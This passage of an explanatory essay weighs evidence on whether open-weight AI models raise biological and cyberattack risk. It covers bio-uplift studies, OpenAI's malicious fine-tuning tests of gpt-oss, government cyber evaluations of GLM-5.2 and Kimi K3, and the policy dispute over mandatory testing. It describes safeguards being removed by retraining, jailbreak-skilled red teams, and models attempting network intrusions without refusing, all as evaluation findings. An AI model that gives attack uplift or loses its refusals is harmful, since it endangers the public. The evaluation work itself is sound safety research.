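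He and Bengio are less hopeful about biology. Bengio wrote that an attacker could develop a pathogen in secret and release it at once, so that defenders would have to look for a cure while it spread. He was describing an AI that had turned against humanity, but a human attacker would have the same head start. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. Good AIs might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to manufacture and administer it. Some defences that need no AI are also missing. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal rule required American companies to screen such orders.

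## What tests of newer open-weight models show

The reply to LeCun is persuasive only if open models can now do dangerous things that earlier ones could not. Researchers have looked for this using benchmarks, which measure how well a model answers questions or completes exercises by itself, and studies of uplift, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than similar people do without it. Neither measures harm, which also requires someone who wants to cause it and defences that fail. In biology, models have mostly scored very well but provided little uplift so far.

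### Biological weapons

The study that LeCun cited to TIME in January 2024 measured how much language models help people plan a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play groups planning such an attack, such as a doomsday cult. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which penalises a plan that is weak in either respect.

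Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. An extra team of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards scored highest, at 5.24, but this seems to be mainly because they read academic papers.

LeCun's claim that current systems do not make bioweapons any easier is stronger than the data support. Because there were so few teams, the published scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8 (a 95% interval). Mouton and colleagues identify the models only as "LLM A" and "LLM B", so the result is not specifically about open models. LLM A also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. Someone with a downloaded open model could have removed the refusals.

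The researchers were more cautious about future models than LeCun's use of their work might suggest. They said that planning an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but they had not measured how far beyond. The risk could change if later models could handle more complex tasks.

RAND later published a paper that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus. They also disputed the main argument that such guidance is not enough, which is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. Their counterexample was Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught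 himself from online sources to build the bomb he used in Norway in 2011.

If they are right, LeCun's explanation for the lack of a catastrophe is wrong, because an open model from his own employer could already help with a biological weapon. But the lack of a catastrophe would then be better evidence for his conclusion, since people would have had a dangerous model for some time without anyone using it to cause an epidemic. That would suggest that something other than the models' weakness is protecting us.

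There are good reasons to doubt that the paper shows this much. Its authors judged the models' instructions but did not have novices follow them in a laboratory. Breivik is one case, picked because he succeeded, and he made explosives, not viruses. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a mostly sympathetic discussion of the paper, leaves open whether AI lowers the practical barrier or makes the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy". Six months before the first version of the paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed existing research and found much of it speculative or weak in method. It concluded that the models of the time did not seem to pose an immediate risk.

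Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

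Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

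So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and the doubling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's own measurements, but not a tripling. However, Anthropic's tests and the trial measured different things.

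This trial is the best evidence for LeCun's argument, because models that outperform experts on biology benchmarks did not turn novices into competent virologists. But it tested closed models from mid-2025, and open models have since caught up with those in general ability. It also did not measure how much the models help people with laboratory training, who need less help.

Newer evidence on biology is more limited. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents at RAND and found that they could begin to operate specialised biological software, which might lower the expertise needed to use it. The researchers called for tests of whether agents can also design things with the software, which would be a more worrying ability.

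### Testing a model after removing its safeguards

A test of an open model as its developer released it can underestimate the danger, because an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, using a method it called malicious fine-tuning, which is described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained one copy on biological tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises, trying to make each as capable as they could.

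The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored about as well as the larger gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This design is better than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, because it assumes the refusals will not last. But OpenAI had an interest in the answer, and the results are benchmark scores, which may overstate what a person could do with the model.

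The comparison with other open models is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and it can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before. After ten such releases, the models could be far more dangerous. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed level of danger avoids this problem, so a developer needs that test as well.

### Cyberattacks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has tested several Chinese open models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 solved 70%.

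GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it to work on ten tasks that involved writing attack code. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Those answers are evidence about the model's safeguards, but they don't show how much it knows about biology, because CAISI did not check whether they were accurate.

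The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month later. CAISI tested it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which LeCun had welcomed under its earlier name in 2023. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

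The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best closed models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Until recently, only a few closed models had done this.

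UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This is a real change from the models LeCun was defending in 2023. But the simulated network was easier to attack than real targets are. It had no human defenders and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The DeepSeek agent in the Zhuhai case worked extensively against real systems and broke into none of them.

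UK AISI estimated that one attack run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker can afford many failed attempts at that price.

### How far open models are behind

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that an open model matches and count the time between the two releases. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. UK AISI gives its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research group Epoch AI published Barry's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

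| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models are roughly six months behind the frontier. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing, but the estimate for GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest that it has narrowed further. The gap also depends on the test. UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

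The lag gives defenders time to prepare. A company with access to the best closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers can download a model as good. UK AISI calls this window short. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. If a lag of four to seven months held, open models would match them between August and November 2026. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well short of them in July, but defenders should not count on having much time left.

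A six-month head start helps much less in biology. Amodei has argued that defending against a pandemic virus takes years even in the best case, as it did with the Covid vaccines.

The lack of a catastrophe so far also provides little evidence about the risks of open models as capable as K3, because Moonshot planned to release K3's weights only in late July 2026.

### Testing, bans and the open letter

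K3 came so close to the best American models, and so cheaply, that it set off a political fight. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios. On 24 July 2026 technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. Only organisations signed the letter, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is not on the list.

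The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", partly because modified versions are hard to trace, and it does not repeat LeCun's claim that the dangers are very widely overstated. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect, and that depending on a few closed models is dangerous too. But it shares LeCun's view of the burden of proof, asking for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which in biology could mean waiting for the first disaster.

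Anthropic published its reply, by Amodei, three days later. He opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models because it would be unlikely to stop terrorists and criminals. He wants the government to keep advanced chips from China, stop companies from copying closed models by training on their outputs at industrial scale, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and says that tests before release should settle such questions.

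Critics call this a ban under another name. The programmer Iaso argued in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that Anthropic had been vague about what the tests would involve, and that requiring them would confine progress to big companies' laboratories. Like LeCun, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic would clearly benefit if its competitors found it harder to release open models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, and many of the letter's other signatories would benefit if releasing them were easier.

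Whether the objection is right depends on what happens to a model that fails a mandatory test. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the release of such a model "should be blocked or reversed", according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. Nobody can reverse an open release, so the test would have to come before it. If a closed model failed, its developer could add filters and monitoring and try again. Filters do little for an open model, so its developer would have to make the model itself less capable of harm or keep the weights private. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make the first option easier, but until those methods work, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on releasing the most dangerous models openly.

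It would not ban all open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss after running a test of this kind on it. Amodei would probably exempt models like Iaso's own example, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen that summarises chat messages. Models like Kimi K3 are harder to classify, and Anthropic has not said whether they would be allowed.

Testing need not take long. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on K3 a week after Moonshot launched it, and four days before the planned release of the weights. But those tests covered only hacking, and an American law could not make a Chinese company wait for the results. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might agree in the case of biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too.
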